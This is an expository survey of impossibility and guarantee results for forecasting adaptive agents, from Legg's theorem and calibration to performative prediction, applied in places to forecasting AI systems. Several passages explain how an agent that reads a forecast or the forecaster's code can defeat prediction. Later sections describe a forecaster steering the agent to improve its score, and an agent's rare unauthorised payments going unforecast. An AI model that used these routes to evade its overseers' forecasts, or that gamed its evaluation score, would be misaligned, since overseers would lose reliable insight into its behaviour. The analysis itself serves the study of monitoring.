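Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that both the forecaster and the agent have enough time to finish computing. The agent needs enough time to copy the forecast, and unless the forecaster also has enough, a failed forecast doesn't show that the agent is unpredictable in principle. But the time each needs depends on the other, because a forecaster who simulates the agent must also simulate the agent's simulation of the forecaster. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that both could ever finish. If only the forecaster finishes, the agent never learns the forecast and can't avoid it. If the forecaster doesn't finish, it can only guess.

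Scriven argued that there could be an agent no forecaster could predict. In "Scriven on Human Unpredictability", Lewis and Richardson accept only the weaker conclusion that for any given forecaster, some possible agent escapes prediction. It is equally true that for any given agent, some possible forecaster can predict it. Giving the agent unlimited computing time doesn't establish Scriven's stronger claim, because the forecaster can have unlimited time too, and then neither ever stops calculating.

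In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst reduces the contrarian to a box with a red light and a green light. The box receives a prediction of which light it will turn on, then turns on the other. Dorst points out that an observer outside the universe could predict the box perfectly, because the box could never respond to that observer's prediction. A forecaster can get much of the same protection by preventing the agent from reading or reproducing the forecast. Against an AI system, the outcome therefore depends on which side has more computing power and on whether the system can access the forecast or the code that produces it.

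### Legg's theorem

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) states the contrarian argument as a theorem about computer programs. Each agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and produces an endless trace of them. A *predictor* is a program that reads the actions so far and always outputs a guess at the next one. It *learns to predict* a trace if it eventually stops making mistakes. There is no limit on how much time or memory a predictor may use. The complexity K of a trace or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

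For any predictor p, there is a simple way to build a trace that p always gets wrong. Give p an empty record and write down the opposite of its guess. Then give p the record so far, write down the opposite of its new guess, and continue. A program that does this needs only the code of p and a few extra lines, which gives Legg's lemma:

For every predictor p there is a computable trace ω such that p is wrong at every step and K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

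The constant c doesn't depend on p. The theorem follows:

If p learns to predict every computable trace of complexity n or less, then K(p) > n − c.

A predictor p that learns every trace of complexity up to n must itself be complex if n is high. Some trace defeats p, and that trace has complexity at most K(p) + c. If K(p) + c were n or less, p would have to learn the trace, which it can't do. So K(p) + c is greater than n.

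Legg shows that this bound is nearly exact. He describes a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that learns every trace of complexity up to n. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts with one whose output matches the record. The predictor must contain the number of those programs that produce output for ever, and no general method can calculate that number. Legg also proves that above some level of complexity, which he puts on the order of 1,000 bits, no one can prove that a particular program is such a predictor.

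The agent in this theorem doesn't have to react to anything. Because the forecaster is deterministic, someone could write out the contrarian trace in advance and play it back. Even when every forecast is wrong, the trace alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent is avoiding the forecasts or following a fixed script.

The theorem covers every computable trace, including ones that would take an extremely long time to compute. Legg proves that a single short predictor can learn every trace whose nth action some program can compute in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After n observations, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that matches the record to predict the next action. That takes up to about 4 trillion steps after 20 actions, and this maximum roughly quadruples with each further action. The trace that defeats this predictor takes too long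 to compute to be one of those it can learn.

This makes Lewis and Richardson's race between forecaster and agent precise. A forecaster with vastly more computing time can, in principle, predict a deterministic agent that has to act in a practical amount of time. The forecaster loses this advantage if the agent can read the forecast, because reversing an answer takes almost no computation.

A contrarian agent can also defeat a predictor that randomises its guesses. Legg notes that the agent can simulate the predictor, estimate the probability of each guess, and take the action the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor is then right no more than about half the time.

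*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a different impossibility argument, about agents smarter than the forecaster. If a person could predict every decision of a system smarter than any person, Yampolskiy argues, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which is a contradiction. But predicting a decision doesn't always require being able to work it out oneself. Someone who has seen a chess program answer the same position a hundred times can predict its reply without understanding the move. Legg also proves that simple predictors can learn arbitrarily complex traces. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any trace that eventually becomes all 0s, however complex its beginning. Yampolskiy accepts that a forecaster could still do better than chance, which is all a behaviour-based forecast needs to do.

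### A predictor-impossibility theorem from 2026

*Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (Altman, July 2026) claims a new result of this kind and uses it to claim a proof that P ≠ NP. This famous open conjecture says that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can check a solution quickly.

Altman starts with a numbered list of machines. Machine i receives every binary string of a certain length and accepts or rejects each one within a time limit. The set to predict is the set of strings that machine i rejects, provided it accepts at least one. A "predictor family" is a procedure that takes any number i and produces a program that correctly identifies this set. The theorem is that no such procedure exists.

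The proof assumes that such a forecaster exists and alters each program the forecaster produces so that the program also accepts the string of all zeros. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result that lets programs refer to their own code, then gives a machine that behaves exactly like the altered prediction about itself. Because this machine accepts at least one string, the forecaster must predict the set of strings the machine rejects. Apart from the string of zeros, the machine would then have to accept exactly the strings that it rejects, which is impossible. The machine is a contrarian that has access to the forecast through the recursion theorem.

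However, the theorem contradicts the paper's assumptions, under which each machine receives finitely many strings and finishes on all of them. A predictor can therefore run machine i on every string it receives and list those the machine rejects. The second machine receives 16 strings, the third 65,536, and the fourth 2 to the power 65,536. No real computer could run the fourth machine on that many strings, but the theorem doesn't limit the predictor's running time.

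Altman assumes both that every machine on the list finishes and that the recursion theorem applies to the list. These assumptions conflict because the form of the recursion theorem Altman uses needs a list of all possible programs, and some programs never finish. Without the assumption that every machine finishes, the proof is the diagonal argument that Turing used for the halting problem and Legg used for predictors. Altman's theorem therefore adds nothing to Legg's result, and the claimed proof that P ≠ NP also fails.

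### A guarantee that holds for every sequence

A forecaster can't be right about every agent, but it can make sure that it does almost as well as the best of several methods. Take N candidate forecasters, which might include a table of past frequencies, a neural network and a coin toss. The *Bayesian mixture* with equal weights gives each possible trace the average of the probabilities that the candidates give it. Write M(x) for the mixture's probability of trace x and pₖ(x) for candidate k's. Then, for every candidate k:

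M(x) = (p₁(x) + … + p_N(x)) / N

M(x) ≥ pₖ(x) / N, because no probability is negative

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ pₖ(x) + log₂ N

The last line shows that the mixture's total log loss over the whole trace is at most log₂ N bits more than the best candidate's, even though nobody knew in advance which candidate would be best. This difference is the forecaster's *regret*, meaning how much worse it did than the best member of a fixed comparison set on the same sequence. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the same proof for unequal starting weights, where the bound relative to a candidate with weight w is log₂(1/w) bits instead of log₂ N.

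With 10 candidates and 1,000 actions, the regret is at most 3.3 bits in total, or 0.0033 bits per action. The limit on the total is the same after a million actions. With a million candidates it would rise only to 19.9 bits, so adding candidates raises the limit slowly, though it takes more computing time. To predict an action, the mixture weights each candidate by the probability it gave to the actions so far. ROTE does the same, but the guarantee covers only a mixture that keeps every candidate.

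The best candidate may also change during a run, for example when a developer retrains the agent. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) extends the mixture to forecasters that switch between candidates. With 10 candidates and 1,000 actions, there are 89,910 ways to switch exactly once. An equal mixture of all of them loses at most 16.5 bits more than the best one, without any advance information about when the switch will come or which candidates it will involve.

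The proof assumes nothing about how the agent chose its actions, so the bound also holds against a contrarian. But it only compares the forecaster with the candidates, which may all predict badly. A contrarian with two actions takes whichever one the forecaster gave the lower probability. That probability is at most one half, so the forecaster loses at least 1 bit every time. A forecaster that always gives each action a probability of one half loses exactly 1 bit, whatever the agent does. The lowest loss per action that a forecaster can guarantee is therefore 1 bit with two actions, and 2 bits with four.

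Choosing the forecast at random doesn't improve this limit if the agent knows the odds of the draw. The agent can take the action with the lower average forecast probability, which is at most 1/2. Because log loss is convex, the expected loss is still at least 1 bit.

A constant forecast of one half is worth including among the candidates because it limits how much the mixture can lose. A forecaster that always gave probability 0.8 to the wrong action would lose 2.32 bits each time, or 2,322 bits over 1,000 actions. A mixture of ten candidates that includes the constant one half can't lose more than 1,003.3 bits.

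The bound also limits how the contrarian can behave. Over 1,000 actions, the contrarian makes the mixture lose at least 1,000 bits. The mixture is never more than 3.3 bits worse than its best candidate, so every candidate must have lost at least 996.7 bits. To defeat the mixture completely, the agent must act so that none of the ten candidates predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. An agent that also has work to do may be unable to act this way, because any regular habit that one of the candidates can pick up will lower the mixture's loss.

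### Calibration against an opponent

A forecaster that can't predict individual actions might still give probabilities that match how often the actions occur. It is *calibrated* if about 70% of the actions it gave a 70% probability occur, and likewise for every other probability it uses. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves that no deterministic forecasting rule can be calibrated on every sequence.

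V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, describes a sequence that defeats any such rule. The agent takes action A whenever the forecast for A is below 50% and takes B otherwise. Every forecast is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A either always or never follows a given forecast, so its frequency also differs from the forecast probability by at least 50 points.

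Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can avoid this by randomising. At each step, the forecaster draws its forecast at random, with odds that depend on the history. The agent may know the method and every past forecast, but it has to act before it sees the new draw (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*). If the draw might land just below 50% or just above it, the contrarian doesn't know which action will contradict the forecast, so it can't make all the low forecasts too low and all the high ones too high.

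Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof. Suppose the forecaster knew the agent's strategy, including any randomness in it. The forecaster could then calculate the true probability of A at each step and announce it, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. If the values were ten points apart, the true probability would be between 65% and 75% whenever the forecaster announced 70%. Over many such steps, A would occur close to 70% of the time. So for every strategy of the agent, some forecasting strategy is nearly calibrated.

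The forecaster doesn't know the agent's strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies when there are finitely many steps, actions and possible forecasts. If the forecaster has a good reply to each of the agent's strategies, including randomised ones, it also has a single randomised strategy that is good against all of them. Hart shows that N³ steps are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 steps are enough for an error of ten percentage points and a million for one percentage point. The proof shows that such a strategy exists without constructing it, although other papers do construct one.

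Rounding forecasts limits how small the calibration error can become. V'yugin proves that if the possible forecasts are always at least some fixed distance apart, an opponent can repeatedly push the error back up to about a quarter of that distance, however long the run. To bring the error down to zero, the forecaster has to round its probabilities more and more finely.

A calibrated forecast may still be useless. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives the example of weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. One forecaster predicts a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another predicts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

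Foster and Hart use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the sum of the calibration error and the refinement score, which measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. Lower is better for both. The forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement score of 0.25, while the perfect forecaster scores 0 on both.

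A badly calibrated forecast can be more useful than a calibrated one. Suppose an agent alternates between A and B, and a forecaster gives A 80% just before each A and 60% just before each B. The Brier score is 0.20, which is better than always forecasting 50%, and the whole score is calibration error. Anyone who kept a record would soon learn that A always follows an 80% forecast and never follows a 60% one. Hart describes forecasting methods that use such records and are guaranteed to beat any other forecaster's Brier score by that forecaster's calibration error.

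Calibration is also weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the agent. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) notes that an uninformed forecaster can imitate an expert who knows the true process. A user can set a stricter test by requiring calibration in particular circumstances, such as after each A and after each B. A forecaster that always assigns 50% would fail this test at once against the agent that alternates between A and B. V'yugin reports a result by Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer that a randomising forecaster can pass any countable list of well-behaved statistical tests. But against a contrarian, a forecaster that passes them all still loses at least 1 bit per action.

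### What would have happened with different forecasts

The mixture's guarantee compares forecasters only on the trace that occurred. If the agent reacts to forecasts, another forecaster would have led to a different trace, which the guarantee doesn't account for.

Suppose an agent always takes A until a forecast for A exceeds 0.8, and from then on tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. The forecaster uses an equal mixture of three constant forecasts for A: 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Its first forecast is 0.75. After one A, the forecast rises to 0.797, and after two it rises to 0.83, which triggers the coin tossing.

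Over 1,000 actions, the mixture loses about 1,000 bits. The best of its three candidates on this trace, the constant 0.5, loses exactly 1,000, so the mixture's regret is at most 1.6 bits, as guaranteed. A forecaster that always predicted 0.8 would never have triggered the change and would have lost only 322 bits, about a third as much.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define *policy regret* as the learner's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had followed the best alternative from the start, with the opponent reacting to that alternative. They point out that a learner can achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the opponent into raising the loss from every option, so that the alternatives look no better than what it did. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise holds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation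 when the opponent adapts.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. To prove this, Arora and colleagues construct an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first choice. If the learner opens with a certain option, every option has a loss of 1 in every later round; otherwise every loss is 0. If the learner chooses that option first with probability p, its expected loss is about p times the number of rounds. It would have lost nothing by always playing a different option. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all options have the same loss within each round. For a learner with ten options, at least one must have a probability of 0.1 or more of being chosen first, so an opponent that targets that option makes the learner's expected loss at least about a tenth of the number of rounds.

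The result is better if the opponent's reactions depend only on the last m rounds. The learner can then divide the run into blocks longer than m, stick with one option throughout each block, and update only between blocks. In each block, only the first m rounds reflect the learner's earlier choices, and the rest show how the opponent responds to the current option. With a fixed number of options and losses between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, this keeps policy regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 100 over 1,000 rounds and 10,000 over a million, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

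Whether an AI system's memory is limited in this sense depends on how people run it. A language model that keeps nothing between sessions can't respond to a forecast from an earlier session. But if a developer retrains the model in response to forecasts, an early forecast can affect every later version, and the guarantee for limited memory no longer applies.

An opponent that knows the learning rule can do even more damage. Arora and colleagues consider EXP3, a standard algorithm that picks options at random and gradually lowers the probability of those with high losses. The opponent runs a copy of EXP3's calculations and sets each option's loss equal to its current probability. They report that the probabilities then even out, so with two options the learner loses about a half per round indefinitely. If the learner instead always chose the same option, the copy would keep lowering that option's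 probability, and the learner's average loss would shrink towards zero.

An agent can also exploit the equal weight these guarantees give to every action. Laplace's rule, which is the mixture of all possible constant forecasts, estimates the probability of A as the number of As so far plus 1, divided by the number of actions so far plus 2. If the agent takes A 990 times and then B ten times, the rule loses 87.8 bits in total, only 7.0 more than the best constant forecast. Its average loss of 0.09 bits per action looks excellent. But it gave the first B a probability of 0.1% and the tenth a probability of 1%, so if the As were routine searches and the Bs were unauthorised payments, it failed to predict the only actions that mattered.

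A forecaster that can recognise high-stakes situations in advance can run a separate mixture for them. With ten candidates, it then loses at most 3.3 bits more than the best candidate over the ten high-stakes actions alone, rather than over all thousand actions. This helps only if at least one candidate gives B a reasonable probability in such situations, and after 990 harmless actions there may be no reason to include such a candidate.

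## What theorems say when the agent learns about the forecaster or sees its forecast

A contrarian agent cares only about proving a forecast wrong. Most agents have other aims and respond to a forecaster only when doing so serves those aims. Such an agent may itself predict the forecaster's behaviour and choose its action accordingly, or it may read a forecast of its own behaviour before acting, without modelling anyone.

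### When both sides learn

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever. Each player sees all past actions and knows its own payoffs but not the others'. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the others might follow, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then follows the plan with the highest expected payoff, giving later payoffs less weight.

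Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players learn to predict each other if every prior contains a *grain of truth*, which means it gives some probability, however small, to what the others actually do. Their forecasts get arbitrarily close to the true probabilities, and play eventually resembles a Nash equilibrium. No player needs to know the others' payoffs or assume that they are rational.

The bound on the Bayesian mixture explains why the forecasts succeed. If a player's prior gives the opponent's true strategy a weight of one in a million, the player's total log loss over an endless game is at most 19.9 bits higher than that of someone who knew the strategy. With two actions, each forecast that is off by at least ten percentage points adds at least 0.029 bits to this difference on average, so the expected number of rounds with an error that large is at most about 690. The bound holds even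 if the opponent reacts to everything the player does, because a strategy specifies a response to every possible history.

A standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player scores more by defecting than by cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will then defect for ever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect first and never stop. Each player's prior includes that strategy, so both priors contain a grain of truth. The players end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever.

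Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example fails if the set of strategies is widened to include ones such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action. The best reply to the wider set is no longer in the set.

### Why best replies fall outside the prior

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) argued that this problem is general. In many games it is hard to find any plausible family of priors that includes the strategies players with those priors would adopt.

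Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, explain the point with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails; A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose each player cares only about the current round and believes the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias. Unless a player's estimate of that bias makes heads and tails equally good choices, its best reply is to show one side for certain. Neither player is then tossing a coin, so each player's true strategy lies outside the other's prior.

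Suppose each player estimates the other's bias with Laplace's rule and shows heads when indifferent. A then shows heads 3 times, tails 7 times, heads 11 times, tails 15 times and so on, with each run four rounds longer than the last. After the first 40 rounds, B's forecast that A will show heads stays between 40% and 60%, even though A's next action is never random.

An onlooker who always predicted that A would repeat its last action would do much better, erring only at the end of each run, or 6 times in the first 105 rounds. A's share of heads also approaches one half, the equilibrium value. Foster and Young therefore limit their claim to prediction by the players, and accept that average play may look regular to an observer. The onlooker's rule works because A isn't responding to the onlooker. If B adopted the rule and acted on it, B would win nearly every round, and A's record of B's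 actions would change.

### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young prove that in some games, rational players cannot learn to predict each other's actions with any prior or learning rule, Bayesian or not.

The players repeat matching pennies forever. Before the first round, each payoff shifts by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range, and each player learns only its own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational, meaning they always choose the plan with the highest expected payoff given their forecasts. They can look far ahead, as long as they give later payoffs less weight. They can use any forecasting rule based only on the actions so far.

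A player *learns to predict* if the average squared gap between its forecast and the opponent's true probabilities shrinks to zero. The player only has to forecast the odds of a coin toss, not the result, and occasional bad forecasts are allowed. The theorem is that if the shifts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

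The reason is easiest to see for players who look only one round ahead. If A's forecast leads it to show heads for certain, and B forecasts well, B will expect heads and show tails. But if A also forecasts well, it will expect tails and won't show heads. So both players can forecast accurately only if at least one of them randomises. A perfectly rational player randomises only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. If A values a win on heads at 1.04, every other win at 1 and losses at −1, it must forecast that B will show heads with probability exactly 2/4.04, or about 49.5%. Only finitely many forecasts are possible after a given number of rounds, because there are only finitely many histories. If the payoff is drawn from a continuous range, the probability that the forecast it requires is one of these is zero.

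The full proof takes more steps because players who look ahead might follow elaborate conditional plans. It starts by supposing that both players may learn to predict for some set of payoffs that has positive probability. They must then eventually reach a long stretch of rounds in which both forecasts are almost certain to be nearly right.

During that stretch, neither player can expect to gain much. Each could secure roughly zero by tossing a fair coin in every round, so neither expects much less than zero. Because one player's win is almost exactly the other's loss, with accurate forecasts their expected payoffs add up to roughly zero, so neither expects much more than zero.

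Both players must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch. If A were nearly certain to show heads in some round, B would forecast this, almost certainly win that round, and toss fair coins from then on. That plan would earn B clearly more than zero, which contradicts the previous step.

Since A randomises throughout the stretch, it must be indifferent between two plans: showing heads every time and showing tails every time, each followed by its best continuation. If both of A's payoffs for showing heads rise by the same amount and the stretch is long enough, the value of the heads plan always rises by more than the value of the tails plan, so at most one size of increase makes the two equal. A random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of equalling that size. The stretch could begin after any of countably many histories, but the probabilities still add up to zero,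 which contradicts the starting assumption.

Foster and Young extend the result to any finite game in which the shifts are normally distributed. These shifts can be large enough to turn the game into one like matching pennies, so the same failure has a nonzero probability.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* proves that when players look one round ahead, at least one forecast is bad in every round. For patient players, it proves only that someone's average error doesn't shrink to zero. Neither result shows that every forecast fails, and the abstract accordingly claims substantial errors "a positive fraction of the time".

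The proof also assumes that agents optimise exactly. An agent that only favours better actions, as in the quantal response model, randomises even when it isn't indifferent between actions, so a small shift in its payoffs changes its probabilities only slightly. The proof doesn't rule out two such agents learning to predict each other. It also doesn't apply to a forecaster who only watches, because the failure arises when each player's forecast determines an action that the other can see.

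### A shared oracle

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have tried to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about which of those strategies another agent is using. One approach is to let each agent run the other's program, but *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains that this fails when each program has to simulate the other, as in Lewis and Richardson's race.

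The paper's solution is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs without running them. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random. The program being asked about can also query the oracle, even about itself.

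An oracle can handle a contrarian program by answering at random. Such a program might ask the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be false. If the oracle instead tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability is exactly one half. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent with the program's behaviour, although nobody can predict the individual output.

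Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to build a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy. An agent in this class holds a prior over the whole class, and its best reply is also in the class. To choose between two actions, the agent queries the oracle for the one with the higher expected payoff. When the expected payoffs are equal, the oracle may randomise, which lets agents that always maximise expected payoff play the mixed strategies that matching pennies requires.

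The 2016 paper concentrated on agents that don't know which game they are in. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), who include two of that paper's three authors, write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier work didn't fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the proof, showing that in a repeated game with computable payoffs, Bayesian agents that share an oracle and hold a suitable prior over the class come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. They also drop the 2016 paper's requirement that each agent know the others are Bayesian.

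This result is compatible with Foster and Young's, which assumes that payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range. Only countably many payoffs are computable, so such a draw almost never lands on one. The restriction to computable payoffs matters little in practice, since any number stored in a computer is computable. The oracle is a more demanding assumption, because many different oracles satisfy the definition and the agents must all consult the same one.

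No program can compute a reflective oracle, even to within a third. If one could, a deterministic program could calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite, so no answer would be correct. Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle can still be *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answers, though it cannot determine at any point how close its guesses are.

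Their procedure fills in a table of answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It tests whether the table is consistent by running the programs in those questions for k steps, then adds another question and backtracks whenever no consistent extension exists. With ten questions, there are already about 10³⁰ ways to fill in the table, so this isn't a usable method for a forecaster. The result shows that agents in a very wide class can predict one another without contradiction, but it gives no reason to expect that two separately built AI systems will behave as if they shared an oracle.

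Another difficulty is that agents that don't know what game they are playing may learn to predict only what happens while they keep to their routines. Leike and colleagues describe two such agents playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the coins match and the first agent wins in two rounds out of three. The second could win every round by showing the opposite of the next coin in the pattern. It never tries this because its prior gives a very high probability to receiving nothing for ever if it departs from its routine. The first agent has a similar prior, so neither gathers evidence about what would happen if it did something else.

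The remedy in both papers is *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the agent explore enough to learn the game, and the probability that each agent's strategy is close to a best reply then approaches 1. A forecaster that only reads traces can't explore, so if two agents were stuck in a routine, the forecaster couldn't tell from their trace what either might do outside it.

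### When the agent reads the forecast

An agent that reads a forecast of its own behaviour can respond to it without reasoning about the forecaster. The forecaster announces a probability p that the agent will take action A, and the agent then takes A with some probability r(p). The announcement is accurate if r(p) = p. A forecast that alters the behaviour it describes is called *performative*.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public forecast can be right once people react to it. They argued that it can if the forecaster knows how people react and the reaction is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in behaviour. For a single probability, the argument takes a few lines:

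r(0) − 0 ≥ 0, because r(0) is a probability

r(1) − 1 ≤ 0, because r(1) is a probability too

A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere in between. At that value of p, r(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

Suppose an agent sees a forecast that it will take action A with probability p, and then takes A with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. If the forecast is 1, the agent takes A only 20% of the time, and if it is 0, the agent takes A 80% of the time. A forecast of 0.5 is accurate because it solves p = 0.8 − 0.6p.

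A forecaster who doesn't know the formula can try *refitting*, which means announcing a forecast, measuring how often the agent takes A, and announcing that frequency next. Starting from 0.9, the next forecasts are 0.26, 0.64 and 0.41, and they continue towards 0.5. Each refit multiplies the forecast's difference from 0.5 by −0.6, so the forecast overshoots 0.5 every time, but by less and less.

If the agent reacts more strongly, taking the action with probability 1.25 − 1.5p (cut off at 0 and 1), the accurate forecast is again 0.5. Each refit now multiplies the forecast's distance from 0.5 by −1.5, so the forecasts move away from 0.5 until they swing between 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows the same strong reaction when the forecaster moves only halfway from the old forecast to the measured frequency.

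| Refit | Mild reaction, from 0.9 | Strong reaction, from 0.6 | Strong reaction, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A forecaster that retrains on the latest data may therefore not find an accurate forecast, even if one exists. Caution helps in this example, but the table leaves out measurement error. With 100 actions between refits, a measured frequency near one half typically differs from the true rate by about five percentage points.

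Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, generalised this analysis to machine-learning models. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that refitting would leave it unchanged. Refitting is certain to converge to a stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move for each unit of change in the model. γ is the loss function's minimum curvature, and β limits how fast the loss function's slope can change as the model or the data changes. For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition requires r(p) to change by less than p does. The mild reaction meets this condition because its slope has magnitude 0.6, but the strong reaction doesn't.

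No forecast can be accurate for V'yugin's contrarian agent, which takes action A exactly when the forecast probability of A is below 0.5. Grunberg and Modigliani's argument that an accurate forecast exists doesn't apply, because it requires behaviour to vary continuously with the forecast, and this agent's behaviour jumps at 0.5. Randomising the forecast doesn't help, because the agent sees the drawn forecast before it acts.

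*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) relaxes the definition of accuracy, counting forecasts as accurate if a chosen collection of statistical tests can't distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated from the forecasts. It shows that such forecasts are always achievable, however they influence behaviour, but often undesirable. This standard can be very weak. For example, if a forecaster tosses a coin to announce either 0.49 or 0.51, the contrarian takes A half the time, so the average forecast matches the average outcome even though every forecast is wrong by about 50 percentage points.

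### What an accurate forecast is worth

A published forecast can be exactly right and still be useless. In the example with the mild reaction, the accurate forecast of 0.5 has a log loss of 1 bit per action, the same as a coin toss. The agent would be more predictable if the announced forecast were false. A forecaster who told the agent 0.9 and privately predicted 0.26 would have a log loss of only 0.83 bits per action.

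A forecaster scored on its announcements can profit from this too. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, give the quantity such a forecaster would minimise, the *performative risk*. It is the model's expected loss on the outcomes that the model itself brings about:

PR(f) = expected loss of f on outcomes drawn from D(f)

Let D(f) be the distribution of outcomes when model f is in use. The model is stable if refitting it to D(f) leaves it unchanged, but a stable model need not minimise the average loss on the outcomes its use produces. Suppose an agent tends to do what is forecast, taking action A with probability 0.1 + 0.8p when the announced probability is p. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, and repeated refitting converges to it from any starting point. If the forecaster announces 0.04 instead, the agent does A about 13%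 of the time, and the average log loss falls from 1.00 to 0.66 bits. The forecast of 0.04 is too low by a factor of about three, but it scores better because it makes the agent's behaviour more predictable.

When the agent can see the forecasts, low log loss on live data is weak evidence that the forecaster understands the agent, because the forecaster can also lower its loss by steering the agent. Training directly on that score would reward such steering. Scoring the forecaster on runs where the agent can't see the forecasts removes this reward, but the score then measures only how well it predicts the agent's behaviour without them.

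There may also be several accurate forecasts. Suppose that when the forecast probability of A is p, the agent takes A with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is further from 0.5 than p is unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. Those three forecasts are accurate. Repeatedly refitting the forecast to the agent's behaviour moves it towards 1 from any start above 0.5 and towards 0 from any start below it. The agent always takes A if the forecaster announces 1 and never does if the forecaster announces 0, so the forecaster can't choose between these forecasts on accuracy alone.

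### Whether better prediction can settle the interaction

In a position paper, Trivedi and colleagues argue against relying on prediction at all when agents adapt to one another. They call an AI system "solipsistic" if its developers train and test it as though the world would not respond to it. They argue that such a system, however capable, is unlikely to be cooperative, and they reject the reply that adaptation merely makes prediction harder.

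They argue that before a system is in wide use, nobody has data on how people and other AI systems will behave once they know about it. Others can also respond to any action taken on a prediction. There are too many possible combinations of everyone's behaviour to model, so modellers usually treat the other agents as fixed, which repeats the original mistake.

The point about missing data holds for any record made before deployment, but it is weaker against a forecaster who keeps learning afterwards. Kalai and Lehrer's players begin with no record of each other and still learn to predict each other's play, if their priors contain a grain of truth. Refitting can also converge after a forecast has changed behaviour. A developer could show different forecasts to small random groups and measure the reaction before releasing anything widely. The theorems don't guarantee in general that the prior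 will contain a grain of truth, or that the reaction will be mild enough for refitting to converge.

Trivedi and colleagues also present a proposition that gives conditions for a system to be *self-undermining*, meaning that a change that improves its performance on historical data worsens its performance after deployment. Other agents must choose their best responses to the system, and those responses must change smoothly as the system changes. The historical patterns the system exploits must last only while the other agents don't adapt, and their adaptations must harm the system. If the responses are strong enough, this harm outweighs the direct benefit of the change.

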